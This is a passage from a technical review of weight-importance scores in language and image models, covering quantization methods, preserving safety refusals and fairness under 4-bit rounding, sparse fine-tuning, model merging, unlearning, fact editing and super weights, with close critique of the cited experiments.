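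The model has to fit these connections through a layer only 256 numbers wide, so it cannot set each one independently, and some are side effects of others. For example, the model can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which "E" follows the token "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues call a connection like this an interference weight, meaning one that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

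Each connection received two scores. "Effectiveness" uses the Fisher information to estimate how much the predictions would change if the connection were absent. "Helpfulness" is the actual rise in loss when the connection is removed, so it is negative for a harmful connection. The connection to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN".

The results for effectiveness are encouraging for scores based on the Fisher information. In a sample of 1,111 connections, the most effective ones were all helpful, while those of middling effectiveness were some helpful and some harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the loss by only about 0.01, so interactions among more than 200 million low-scoring connections did little harm. But effectiveness is a deletion score based on the model's own predictions, so these results don't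 directly support the criticality score.

The model's performance also depended on many connections. In a larger random sample, nearly half were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that retaining 90% of the total helpfulness would require 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is almost three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that a better choice of units would give a shorter list of important connections.

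Engineers who use a criticality ranking cannot simply work with connections like these instead of weights, because they can only round, freeze or retrain the weights that the model stores. Each stored weight in the row for "IN" contributes to the direct connections from "IN" to all 4,096 possible next tokens, some useful and some harmful. Its criticality score combines all of these effects, and no change to the stored weights removes just one connection.

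## Protecting fairness and safety weights during quantization

Rounding is the use of a criticality ranking that best fits the theory. Rounding errors behave much like random noise, so the harm they cause depends mainly on curvature. An engineer can reduce that harm by leaving the weights with the highest curvature unrounded.

A 4-bit code has only 16 possible values. Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.75 to 0.75 and the 16 values are evenly spaced, 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.31 becomes 0.35, an error of 0.04. If one weight in the group is 7.5, the values have to cover −7.5 to 7.5 and lie 1.0 apart, so every other weight becomes 0.5 or −0.5. Keeping the large weight at 16 bits would restore the 0.1 spacing for the rest. A weight can therefore be worth keeping at 16 bits either because the loss is sensitive to it or because it forces wider spacing on the rest of its group.

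### Squared gradients in SqueezeLLM

Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *SqueezeLLM*, used squared gradients to decide where the stored values should lie. Instead of spacing them evenly, they chose the values that minimize

Σ I(wᵢ) × (wᵢ − rounded wᵢ)²

where I(wᵢ) is the average squared gradient over 100 samples of general web text. This pulls the stored values towards sensitive weights. For example, if weights of 0.2 and 0.4 must share one value and their scores are 9 and 1, the best shared value is 0.22 rather than 0.30.

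They also kept 0.05% of the weights at 16 bits because of their high scores, and another 0.4% because of their unusual size. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-7B at 3 bits. The original model's perplexity is 7.08, and quantizing to 3 bits with evenly spaced values raises it to 28.26.

| Weights kept at 16 bits | Clustering without scores | Clustering with scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.08 | 7.75 |
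| 0.05% | 8.10 | 7.67 |
| 0.45% | 7.61 | 7.56 |

The scores made a very large difference when every weight had to be rounded. Once 0.45% of the weights were kept exact, using the scores in the clustering gained only another 0.05. Keeping more than 0.05% of the sensitive weights brought little further benefit. Computing the scores took 20 seconds, and the clustering took 11 minutes.

*AWQ* (2023) found a similar concentration with a different criterion. Keeping 0.1% to 1% of the weights at 16 bits helped greatly when they were chosen by the inputs they receive, but not when they were chosen by their own size or at random. The resulting method, also called AWQ, stores no weights separately and instead enlarges the weights on important inputs before rounding, which makes their relative errors smaller.

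Squared gradients seem to be an adequate substitute for curvature here. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) used each to choose the precision of each layer in a Mistral model. At a budget of 3 bits, perplexity was 5.268 with a direct estimate of curvature and 5.302 with squared gradients. Researchers usually compute the scores on the original model, which is a more serious concern. *ScaleBITS* (2026) points out that heavy rounding can change a model so much that these scores no longer predict the effect of further changes, so it computes them on the rounded model.

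### The fairness and safety losses

SqueezeLLM protects a model's ability to predict ordinary text, but this doesn't guarantee that the quantized model will still refuse harmful requests. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) found that perplexity doesn't reliably indicate safety in 4-bit models. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Gradient Computation for SqueezeLLM*, the code that computes the scores accepts any set of examples, so one could replace the web text with examples of the behaviour to protect.

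Al Hakim and colleagues did something close to this in January 2026, and their study appeared in the Findings of ACL that July. They computed squared gradients on 128 examples for each aspect, using these data:

| Aspect | Target data | General data to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Pairs of completions from StereoSet, a test of stereotypes | English Wikipedia |
| Safety | Harmful requests from AdvBench | Ordinary instructions from Dolly |

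A weight's final score is the sum of its fairness score and its safety score, after subtracting β times its general score from each. In the main experiments, β was 1, the 60% of weights with the highest final scores stayed at 16 bits, and AWQ rounded the other 40% to 4 bits.

Each StereoSet example has a context, a stereotypical completion and an anti-stereotypical one. If L_s and L_a are the losses on the two completions, the fairness loss is |L_s − L_a|, which is zero when the model finds them equally likely. The gradient of an absolute value is the gradient of what is inside it, with the sign possibly reversed, and squaring removes the sign:

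(d|L_s − L_a|/dw)² = (dL_s/dw − dL_a/dw)²

This holds except at an exact tie, where the gradient is undefined. A weight with a gradient of 3 on both completions scores 0, because changing it makes both more or less likely together. A weight with gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 scores 1. The fairness score measures how much changing a weight shifts the model's preference between the two completions, and it removes much of the effect of general language ability before any subtraction.

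Al Hakim and colleagues justify squared gradients as an approximation to the Fisher diagonal, but this score isn't a Fisher term. If the model had to choose between just these two completions and picked the stereotypical one with probability p, the Fisher information for that choice would be p(1 − p) times the squared gradient above. Leaving out p(1 − p) helps because the score doesn't shrink when the model strongly prefers one completion. But the score also doesn't depend on which completion the model prefers, so keeping the top-scored weights exact preserves the original model's preferences, whether or not they are fair.

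The safety loss is harder to interpret, because Al Hakim and colleagues describe it only as the usual loss on AdvBench and don't say which replies they used. AdvBench pairs each harmful request with the opening of a reply that complies. If they used those openings, the score measures how strongly each weight affects the probability of complying. That may work better than using refusals. In the earlier example of a model that refuses with probability 0.98, the refusal weight's squared gradient would be about 2,400 times as large on a compliant reply as on a recorded refusal, because the model gives the compliant reply a low probability.

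Adding the fairness and safety scores lets the loss with larger gradients dominate the ranking. The gradients can differ in scale because the fairness loss compares two completions of one sentence, while the safety loss covers a reply to a request.

Subtraction also makes less sense for choosing 60% of the weights than for choosing a few. The method rounds the weights with the lowest scores, which are those that matter most to general text. Weight D in the earlier table has a difference of −12, so it ranks below a weight that affects nothing and has a difference of 0. The method would keep that useless weight exact before D, even though D matters a great deal to the target behaviour.

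### Results in English, Korean and Arabic

The largest effects were on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in several languages. Al Hakim and colleagues ran each model three times, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each reply as safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or not a natural sentence). These are the percentages of safe replies:

| Model | Language | Original | 4-bit | 4-bit with protection |
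|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

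(All three are the versions trained to follow instructions.)

The Llama results in Korean and Arabic are implausibly good. The protected model keeps 60% of the original weights and rounds the other 40%, so it should at best match the original. Rounding errors could push a model towards refusing, but they are extremely unlikely to produce a gain of more than 50 points in two languages, especially as rounding all the weights had the opposite effect. Variation between runs can't explain the gain either, since the original model's standard deviation was 6.4 points in Korean and 1.3 in Arabic.

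The result is stranger still because the protected model must have written valid replies far more often than the original Llama did. In Korean, 58.1% of the original's replies were invalid and 26.3% were unsafe. In Arabic, 46.0% were invalid and 21.4% were unsafe. Al Hakim and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the protected model, but 66.1% of its Korean replies and 89.1% of its Arabic replies were safe, so at most 33.9% and 10.9% can have been invalid.

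It is not obvious how keeping some of the original weights would improve a model's Korean. The cause seems more likely to be a difference between the runs, such as a different prompt format, different sampling settings, or a tendency to refuse in English. Publishing the replies would probably make the cause clear. Until then, the Korean and Arabic figures for Llama are weak evidence that the method protects safety.

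Invalid replies also complicate the claim that plain quantization makes models less safe in other languages. Among valid replies, Llama's safe share fell from 37% to 30% in Korean after rounding but rose from 60% to 69% in Arabic. Safety in Arabic appeared to fall because more of the replies were incoherent.

The English tests, Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI, have a related weakness, because their classifiers apparently counted nonsense as harmful. SmoothQuant, another quantization method in the study, broke Gemma so badly that nearly all its MultiJail replies were invalid, and the same model got an attack success rate of 100% on both English tests.

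The improvements on these two tests were modest. On the 939 requests of Do-Not-Answer, Llama's attack success rate was 6.1% originally, 6.0% after rounding and 4.3% with protection. The 4.3% came from the best of nine combinations of β and the fraction kept, and the other eight averaged 5.1%. For each of the 300 requests in HEx-PHI, the researchers generated replies with 49 sampling settings and judged the worst one. The original Llama gave 29 harmful replies, the rounded one 27 and the protected one 22. The protected Gemma did no better than the original on HEx-PHI and no worse, while on Do-Not-Answer protection recovered a little over half of what rounding had lost.

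### Fairness and general ability

Rounding did less damage to fairness, so protection had less to restore. On a part of StereoSet that the scoring didn't use, where the ideal is to prefer the stereotype 50% of the time, the original Llama did so 49.8% of the time, the rounded version 50.4% and the protected version 50.0%. With 2,122 examples, each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, although comparisons between the models are more precise because they were tested on the same examples. The models were more biased on CrowS-Pairs, where they preferred the more stereotypical English sentence 61% to 65% of the time, and protection kept these figures within 1.6 points of the original.

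The clearest gain was on Jigsaw, which tests whether a model can recognize toxic comments equally well when they mention different groups. Rounding lowered Gemma's score from 0.487 to 0.412, and protection brought it back to 0.477. But random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, so the original Gemma had no useful ability for protection to preserve. The appendix also gives different figures from the main results for the same test. The original Llama scores 0.739 in the main results and 0.567 in the appendix. That gap is about 40 times as large as the improvement of 0.004 that protection made over the original.

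General ability didn't decline. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older model, the protected Llama won 74.4% of the time, against 66.8% for the original. Plainly rounded models also scored higher than their originals. Llama won 72.1% of the time, and Qwen won 76.5%, up from 70.7%. Rounding shouldn't make a model more helpful, so something besides the change in weights, such as a quirk of the judge, probably affected these scores. It could also have affected the safety results.

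### Comparison with Q-resafe

The closest earlier method comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*. They scored weights on safety examples with the SNIP score. In the full method, they then retrained the selected weights of the rounded model to prefer the original model's replies to its own. The table gives the results for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Share of weights retrained | Attack success (%) | Computing time (GPU hours) |
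|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| None | 42.2 | – |

The rise from 1.6% to 42.2% does not show that identifying the safety weights is critical, although Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence. The 42.2% comes from a model with no retraining, and the best result comes from retraining all the weights, which doesn't require identifying the safety weights. The table does show that retraining 60% of the weights is enough. Retraining a random 60% would have shown whether it matters which weights are chosen.

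Another version, without retraining, kept the selected weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. Across six sampling settings, attack success ranged from 18.2% to 29.8% for the original model and from 30.3% to 42.4% after plain AWQ. With protection, it stayed within 1.3 percentage points of the original in every setting. This is what one would expect if keeping weights exact only prevents damage, and it contrasts sharply with the Korean and Arabic results for Llama-3.1.

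Al Hakim and colleagues compared their own score with SNIP in this role, using Llama-3.1-8B. Lower is better in every column:

| Weights kept at 16 bits | Do-Not-Answer, squared gradients (%) | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP (%) | HEx-PHI, squared gradients (%) | HEx-PHI, SNIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 8.3 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 9.3 |

They conclude that their method outperforms SNIP, but the safety results are mixed. At every fraction of weights kept exact, SNIP did better on Do-Not-Answer but worse on HEx-PHI, where the gaps were three, three and eight replies out of 300. Squared gradients had a clearer advantage on fairness when only 20% of the weights stayed exact, scoring 0.743 on Jigsaw against SNIP's 0.730. However, the SNIP ranking was meant to find only safety weights, while theirs also used fairness examples. The comparison therefore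 tests the choice of data and the subtraction as well as the formula.

Keeping fewer weights exact also did not make the model less safe on HEx-PHI. Attack success fell from 7.3% to 6.7% as the protected share fell from 60% to 20%, yet it was 9.0% with no protection and 9.7% for the original model. If protection worked by preventing rounding damage, the results should move steadily towards those of the original model as the protected share grows. Llama's accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of 11,434 multiple-choice questions about safety, was unexpectedly lower with 20% of the weights exact (73.8%) than with every weight rounded (75.9%), a difference too large to be sampling noise. Mixing the two precisions may have changed how the quantizer treated the remaining weights.

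### The missing random control

Al Hakim and colleagues didn't compare their ranking with a random selection of weights. This control matters more when 60% of the weights are left unrounded than it would at 0.05%. If the harm from rounding adds up over the weights, leaving a random 60% unrounded removes 60% of the expected harm. A useful ranking has to remove clearly more than that, and without the control there is no way to tell whether theirs does.

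One experiment inverted the criticality score, so that it protected the 60% of Gemma's weights that mattered most to general text relative to fairness. The model's summary score on StereoSet, which combines fairness with language ability, was 66.8 originally, 66.0 after plain rounding, 66.5 when weights were protected using the normal criticality score, and 64.9 using the inverted one. This suggests that the choice of weights has some influence. But it is odd that keeping 60% of the weights exact did worse than keeping none, and the test covered only one model and one benchmark.

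A second test applied the normal score with GPTQ, another 4-bit method, on Qwen. SafetyBench accuracy rose from 78.1% to 80.7%, and harmful replies on HEx-PHI fell from 45 to 41. The benefit therefore isn't limited to AWQ, though again a random selection of weights might have done as well.

### How much memory the protection takes

If a share k of the weights has 16 bits and the rest have 4, the average is 16k + 4(1 − k) bits per weight. For a model with eight billion weights, the average in bits is also the size in gigabytes:

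| Weights kept at 16 bits | Average bits per weight | Size of an 8-billion-weight model (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 60% | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| All | 16.0 | 16.0 |

The main experiments therefore used nearly three times the memory of a 4-bit model and lost 60% of the memory saving from quantization. These figures leave out the record of which weights are exact. Marking each weight with one bit would raise the average from 11.2 to 12.2 bits per weight. SqueezeLLM instead stores each exact weight separately along with its position, which takes about 48 extra bits per exact weight, judging by its published model sizes. This adds little to the average when 0.45% of the weights are exact, but at 60% it would bring the average to about 33 bits per weight, twice the size of the original model.

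Rounding every weight to 8 bits takes less memory than protecting 60% of them and needs no safety data. Al Hakim and colleagues also tested an 8-bit floating-point format, and Llama's results stayed within 1.5 points of the original on all six safety measures, including Korean and Arabic. An 8-bit model is therefore the natural baseline for their method, and the main reason to protect 60% of the weights instead is the unexplained gains over the original. Protecting 20% would take less memory than 8 bits, but that setting lowered SafetyBench accuracy.

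Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off at lower precision. For LLaMA-2 7B, keeping 4.5% of the weights exact and rounding the rest to 3 bits used an average of 5.18 bits per weight and gave a perplexity of 5.73. Rounding all the weights to 4 bits used an average of 4.04 bits and gave a perplexity of 5.62. Beyond a small fraction of exact weights, the memory was better used to give every weight an extra bit.

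Keeping scattered weights at 16 bits can also slow a model down, because graphics processors read them inefficiently. Keeping 0.45% of the weights exact slowed SqueezeLLM by around 10%, even with specially written code. Al Hakim and colleagues report no measurements of speed or memory.

Engineers can avoid scattered weights by choosing one precision for a whole block. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search that chooses a 4-bit, 8-bit or 16-bit format for each part of a model. The search estimates the harm from each choice using the error in that part's output, weighted by the squared gradient of the task loss. It then minimizes the total estimated harm within a fixed memory budget that includes the overhead of each format. The final layer, which produces the scores for the next token, accounted for nearly half of the estimated harm from 4-bit rounding. The experts, which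 hold most of the weights, were comparatively robust, so most of the model could use 4-bit formats.

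## Choosing which weights to freeze, train, merge or suppress

A high score means that a small change to a weight would change the loss a lot on individual examples. This is a stronger reason to leave the weight unchanged than to train it, because training helps only if moving the weight in one direction improves the average loss.

One training step with learning rate η moves a weight by −η·g, where g is its average gradient, and changes the loss by about

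−η·g² + ½·h·η²·g²

The first term is the gain. It depends on the square of the average gradient, whereas the criticality score is the average of the squared gradients. The second term is the harm from overshooting, which grows with the curvature h. If the score estimates curvature well, high-scoring weights need smaller steps than other weights.

The highest-ranked weight is not always the best one to train. In the two-weight model, when w1 has drifted up to 3, w2 still ranks first, with a score of 0.125 against 0.114 for w1. But w2 is already at its best value, so training it alone doesn't lower the average loss, while training w1 alone lowers it by 0.118.

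### Freezing during fine-tuning

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to weights that score high on an old task. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar penalty to keep a language model refusing harmful requests while it learns something else. The method, AlignGuard-LoRA, builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each one.

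The method computes the empirical Fisher matrix F and finds the directions in which it is largest. A direction can combine many weights, so this step doesn't rely on premise 4, that interactions are negligible. The method then splits the LoRA update into a part along those directions, Δ, and a remainder, and adds a penalty proportional to ΔᵀFΔ. In the paper's two-dimensional example, F is 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, so for a move of 0.1, ΔᵀFΔ is 0.09 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second. Other penalties stabilize the remainder and discourage overlap between the two parts.

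Das and colleagues report that their method lost up to 50% less alignment than ordinary fine-tuning, and that its scores on standard language tasks were within a few points of those from training all the weights. They measured refusals with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless one-line prompts.

The weak point is that Das and colleagues define F using the loss on the new task, and they say that a large value signals relevance to that task. A penalty based on F therefore holds back the changes that the new task most needs, and a model that learns less will usually also forget less. They report that even small movements along the top directions hurt refusals, but those directions may matter for nearly everything the model does, as the weights with the top raw scores did in the theory-of-mind case. A fairer test would stop ordinary LoRA training at the same task score and compare refusals there.

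Another reason for doubt is that Das and colleagues place the alignment-critical updates they protect in the last six layers of a 30-layer model, while Qi and colleagues found the safety weights of dense models mainly in the middle layers.

### Training a fixed set of weights

FISH Mask, introduced by Sung, Nair and Raffel in *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (2021), is the standard method for training only the top-scored weights. It computes the average squared gradient on about 1,000 examples of the new task, selects the highest-scoring weights once, and trains only those. The main benefit is reduced storage, since only the changed weights and their positions need to be saved for each new version of the model.

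They tested it on BERT-Large, a language model with 330 million weights, using the GLUE collection of language tasks:

| Weights trained | Share of the model (%) | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 82.5 |
| Random | 0.5 | 76.8 |
| Highest Fisher | 0.5 | 82.6 |
| Highest Fisher | 0.08 | 81.3 |
| Biases only | 0.08 | 81.2 |

The score clearly beats random choice. About 40% of the gap comes from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which randomly chosen weights scored 43.2 and the selected ones 61.6. But the last two rows are nearly equal, so at this budget the ranking gained almost nothing over simply choosing the biases. Biases are the constants that a network adds to its sums, and choosing them requires no data or gradients.

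The choice was also robust to how the Fisher was estimated. As few as 32 examples were enough for the best performance, and the true and empirical Fisher both gave a score of 82.5 on the validation data. In 2025, Li and colleagues used the mask differently. They trained all of BERT-Large's weights and then reset half of them to their original values. This worked much better when they kept the changes to the top-scored weights than when they kept a random half.

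A ranking can go out of date during longer training. Sung and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch, updating 0.5% of its weights at a time. Accuracy was 78.5% with one fixed selection and 90.5% when they recomputed the scores after every pass through the data. Ordinary training reached 93.9%. Fine-tuning changes a model much less, which is probably why a fixed selection is good enough for fine-tuning.

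These results, like the mathematics experiment by Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, show that high-scoring weights are efficient to train, but not that they are specific to the task. Selecting weights using one GLUE task and training them on another would test this directly.

### Dividing the gradient by the weight

Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *GEM*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, choose the weights to train by

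|gradient ÷ weight|

The score |g/w| divides a weight's gradient g by its value w, whereas the weight-adjusted gradient multiplies the two. The argument for dividing is that a training step with learning rate η changes a weight by a fraction η × |g/w| of its value, and that a large relative change should affect the model more.

The calculation at the start of this section doesn't support this, because the gain from one step is η·g² regardless of the weight's size. The ratio also isn't scale-invariant, though Kang and colleagues call it that. Switching x1 from centimetres to millimetres raises the ratio a hundredfold for w1 without changing any prediction.

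In practice, ranking by the ratio of gradient magnitude to weight magnitude mostly selects weights that are close to zero. If the weights and gradients in a layer were independent and normally distributed, the top 0.1% of weights by this ratio would on average be about 800 times smaller than a typical weight, while their gradients would be only 1.6 times larger than typical. A useful control would therefore train the smallest weights, chosen without looking at their gradients.

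Yet GEM did well. Training 0.1% of the weights, it had a higher average score over seven tasks than training all of them, in each of three language models. GEM has a second component, however, which gives more of the budget to layers where the ratios are large and evenly spread. Kang and colleagues also tested the ratio without this component, giving every layer the same number of trainable weights. Setting those results beside their random and top-gradient baselines, which also treat all layers equally, separates the two components:

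| Model and task | Random | Top gradient | Ratio, equal layers | Ratio, GEM's allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, film reviews | 89.3 | 88.1 | 85.3 | 89.5 |
| OPT-125M, reading | 61.7 | 61.0 | 59.5 | 63.0 |
| OPT-1.3B, film reviews | 93.2 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| OPT-1.3B, reading | 81.2 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 82.2 |
| Phi-2, film reviews | 94.1 | 94.3 | 93.4 | 94.4 |
| Phi-2, reading | 90.6 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 90.9 |

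When the number of trained weights was split equally among layers, choosing weights by the ratio did worse than choosing them at random in all six cases. The gain therefore seems to come from deciding how many weights to train in each layer, and randomly chosen weights might do just as well with GEM's allocation.

The top-gradient column also counts against gradient rankings. Its average over all seven tasks was 0.8 to 3.6 points below random choice for each of the three models. This conflicts with the FISH Mask results, but Sung and colleagues squared the gradients of individual examples and ranked all the network's weights together instead of layer by layer. Weights with large gradients may also have needed a lower learning rate.

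### Averaging models

Engineers sometimes fine-tune several copies of one model on different tasks and then want a single model that can do them all. The simplest method is to average the copies weight by weight. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, give each copy more influence over the weights to which its predictions are most sensitive:

merged w = Σ λᵢ·Fᵢ·wᵢ / Σ λᵢ·Fᵢ

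Here wᵢ and Fᵢ are the weight's value and Fisher information in model i, and λᵢ is the overall importance of that model. If model i is at a minimum, the curvature argument implies that moving the weight from wᵢ to w raises the model's loss by about ½·Fᵢ·(w − wᵢ)². The weighted average minimizes the sum of these increases, each multiplied by λᵢ.

Suppose a weight is 1 in model A, with a Fisher information of 9, and 3 in model B, with a Fisher information of 1. Averaging the two values weighted by Fisher information gives 1.2, with a predicted total harm of 1.8. A plain average gives 2, with a predicted total harm of 5.

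Merging compares the same weight across different models, while most uses in this section rank the weights within one model. The models must share a starting point so that a given weight has a similar role in each and their weights stay close together. Merging also changes all the weights at once, in directions that aren't random, so it depends on interactions between weights being small.

A model's confidence can distort the balance in merging too. If model A learns its task so well that its Fisher information falls by a factor of 25, the merged value moves from 1.2 to 2.5, close to model B's value, even though A's task is no less important. Raising λ for model A would correct this only if all its scores had shrunk by the same factor.

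Matena and Raffel merged five fine-tuned BERT models for each of three language tasks. The weighted average beat the plain one every time and performed about as well as averaging the five models' predictions, which takes five times as much computation. When they merged an image model with versions of it fine-tuned for unusual kinds of images, the weighting raised accuracy on ordinary images by about one point. In later tests by Li and colleagues, the gain over plain averaging ranged from 0.1 to about five points. The weighting therefore seems worth trying when there are data to compute it, though its advantage varies a lot.

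### Making a model forget

Unlearning means removing the influence of some training data, for example because a person has asked a company to delete their photographs. Retraining without the data is the reliable method, but it is slow. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) instead shrink the weights that are far more sensitive to the unwanted data than to the training data as a whole.

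Let f be a weight's score on the data the network should forget, and d its score on all the training data. If f > α·d, the method multiplies the weight by λ·d/f or 1, whichever is smaller. Otherwise, it leaves the weight unchanged. With the usual settings for a small image classifier, α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight with f = 5 and d = 1 stays the same, while a weight with f = 20 and d = 1 shrinks to 5% of its value.

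Foster and colleagues present this gradual shrinking as an improvement on deletion. With these settings, however, every selected weight loses at least 90% of its value, which is close to deletion. For a face-recognition task they used α = 50 and λ = 0.1, which removes at least 99.8% of each selected weight's value.

Ignoring a weight's size matters less here than in ordinary deletion, because the method compares two scores for the same weight. Multiplying both scores by w² would leave their ratio unchanged, as would any change of units. The threshold is less robust, because saturation on the unwanted examples could lower f so far that few weights pass the threshold.

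To judge the results, Foster and colleagues compared the shrunken network with one retrained without the unwanted images. They also ran a membership inference attack, which guesses from a network's outputs whether an image was in its training data. The table shows three of their tests on the same type of classifier, with the percentage of the unwanted images that each network labelled correctly and the percentage that the attack identified as training data:

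| Images to forget | Measure | Original | Retrained | Shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mushrooms | Labelled correctly | 80.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Identified by attack | 95.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sea pictures within a wider category | Labelled correctly | 96.3 | 91.5 | 75.4 |
| | Identified by attack | 90.8 | 52.1 | 21.8 |
| 100 random images | Labelled correctly | 95.3 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| | Identified by attack | 75.8 | 74.2 | 72.7 |

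The mushroom result was excellent, and accuracy on the other classes fell by less than one percentage point. In a similar test on rockets, the method took two minutes and changed 1.7% of the weights, while retraining took 30 minutes.

Shrinking the weights worked less well when the unwanted images resembled the rest. A network that has never seen the sea pictures can still label most of them because it learns the wider category from other pictures, but shrinking the weights damaged this ability too. In a larger network, shrinking removed too little on the same test. The attack identified 82% of the images afterward, compared with 66% after retraining. We can't tell from the random images whether the method works, because the original network was already about as close to the retrained one as the shrunken network was.

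These tests all concern image classifiers. Cai and colleagues, whose ratio for language models appears earlier, scale the change an edit makes to each weight rather than the weight itself. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a rule closer to deletion. It excludes weights that matter for behaviour worth preserving, ranks the remaining weights within each matrix by how much removing them should reduce the unwanted responses, and sets the top ones to zero together. Ranking within each matrix cancels differences in scale between matrices. But the method doesn't recompute the scores as it removes weights, so redundancy among weights can still make the ranking inaccurate.

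### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

All of these methods assume that finding the weights a behaviour depends on shows an engineer where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, could reproduce.

They located each fact with causal tracing. For a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they added noise to the model's representation of "Paris", which makes the right answer unlikely. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

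They also used the editing method ROME to replace the fact with a false one by changing a single layer, and repeated this at different layers. The tracing results barely predicted how well the edits worked. At layer 6, where engineers normally apply ROME to this model, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

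These percentages make the result look stronger than it is. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. The further tests are more convincing. They applied four editing methods to five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than another 3.2%.

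Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Their experiment used causal tracing, which measures where activations carry information, so it doesn't directly test criticality scores. A gradient of the editing loss is more relevant to editing because it measures how the desired output responds to small changes in each weight. Repeating the experiment with criticality scores in place of tracing could show whether they also predict the success of a large edit.

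### Super weights

A weight whose removal wrecks the whole model should be the best test of whether importance is a good guide to training. Apple's *The “Super Weight”* reports that deleting one particular weight in Llama-7B makes the model write gibberish, while deleting thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, does little harm. The researchers find these super weights by running the model once and looking for extreme spikes in the activations. The spike that a super weight creates persists through the later layers and makes common filler words less likely.

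*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, July 2026) re-examined the claim. Deleting the weights that the original study had identified caused collapse in all five models where the researchers tried it. In OLMo-1B, for example, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. Five other models showed no effect, but there the researchers deleted the two largest weights instead of looking for activation spikes. This confirms that size alone doesn't identify super weights, as Apple had already reported. It doesn't show that those five models have none, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that deleting super weights damages only some language models.

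Their training experiment is more informative. They trained small sets of weights in OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing scores about 25%:

| Weights trained | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7 |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.3 |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.3 |
| The same 4,096 and their neighbours | 36,864 | 25.6 |
| Random weights in the same type of matrix | 4,096 | 64.2 |

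Changing the 4,096 selected weights clearly did great harm. The result differed by 38 points from that of changing 4,096 random weights. The random result comes from a single run, but ordinary variation between runs couldn't explain a gap that large.

It is less clear that the harm came from super weights. Apple lists only two for OLMo-1B, and in 1,000 samples of text Subramanian and colleagues found only 58 positions that ever produced the largest spikes. Most of the trained weights therefore can't have been super weights. Subramanian and colleagues write in their methods section that they selected the weights by size, but in their limitations section that they used the positions from the original study.

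The failure may also be due to too large a step size. Subramanian and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout and attribute the collapse partly to high curvature at these weights. If they are right, much smaller steps might have worked. Their measurements on another model give this explanation mixed support. Candidate super weights had 2.5 times the curvature of random weights on average, but the median ratio was 0.86. The typical candidate was therefore no more sensitive than a random weight, and a few extreme cases raised the average.

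Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a weight's importance doesn't imply that it can be trained in isolation. That is true of the weights they chose, but FISH Mask and the mathematics experiment, which used gradients on the new task to select far larger sets, show that training only high-scoring weights can work very well. Subramanian and colleagues selected weights without reference to the task, so their result is weak evidence about task-specific rankings.

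### Whether a useful ranking has to explain the behaviour

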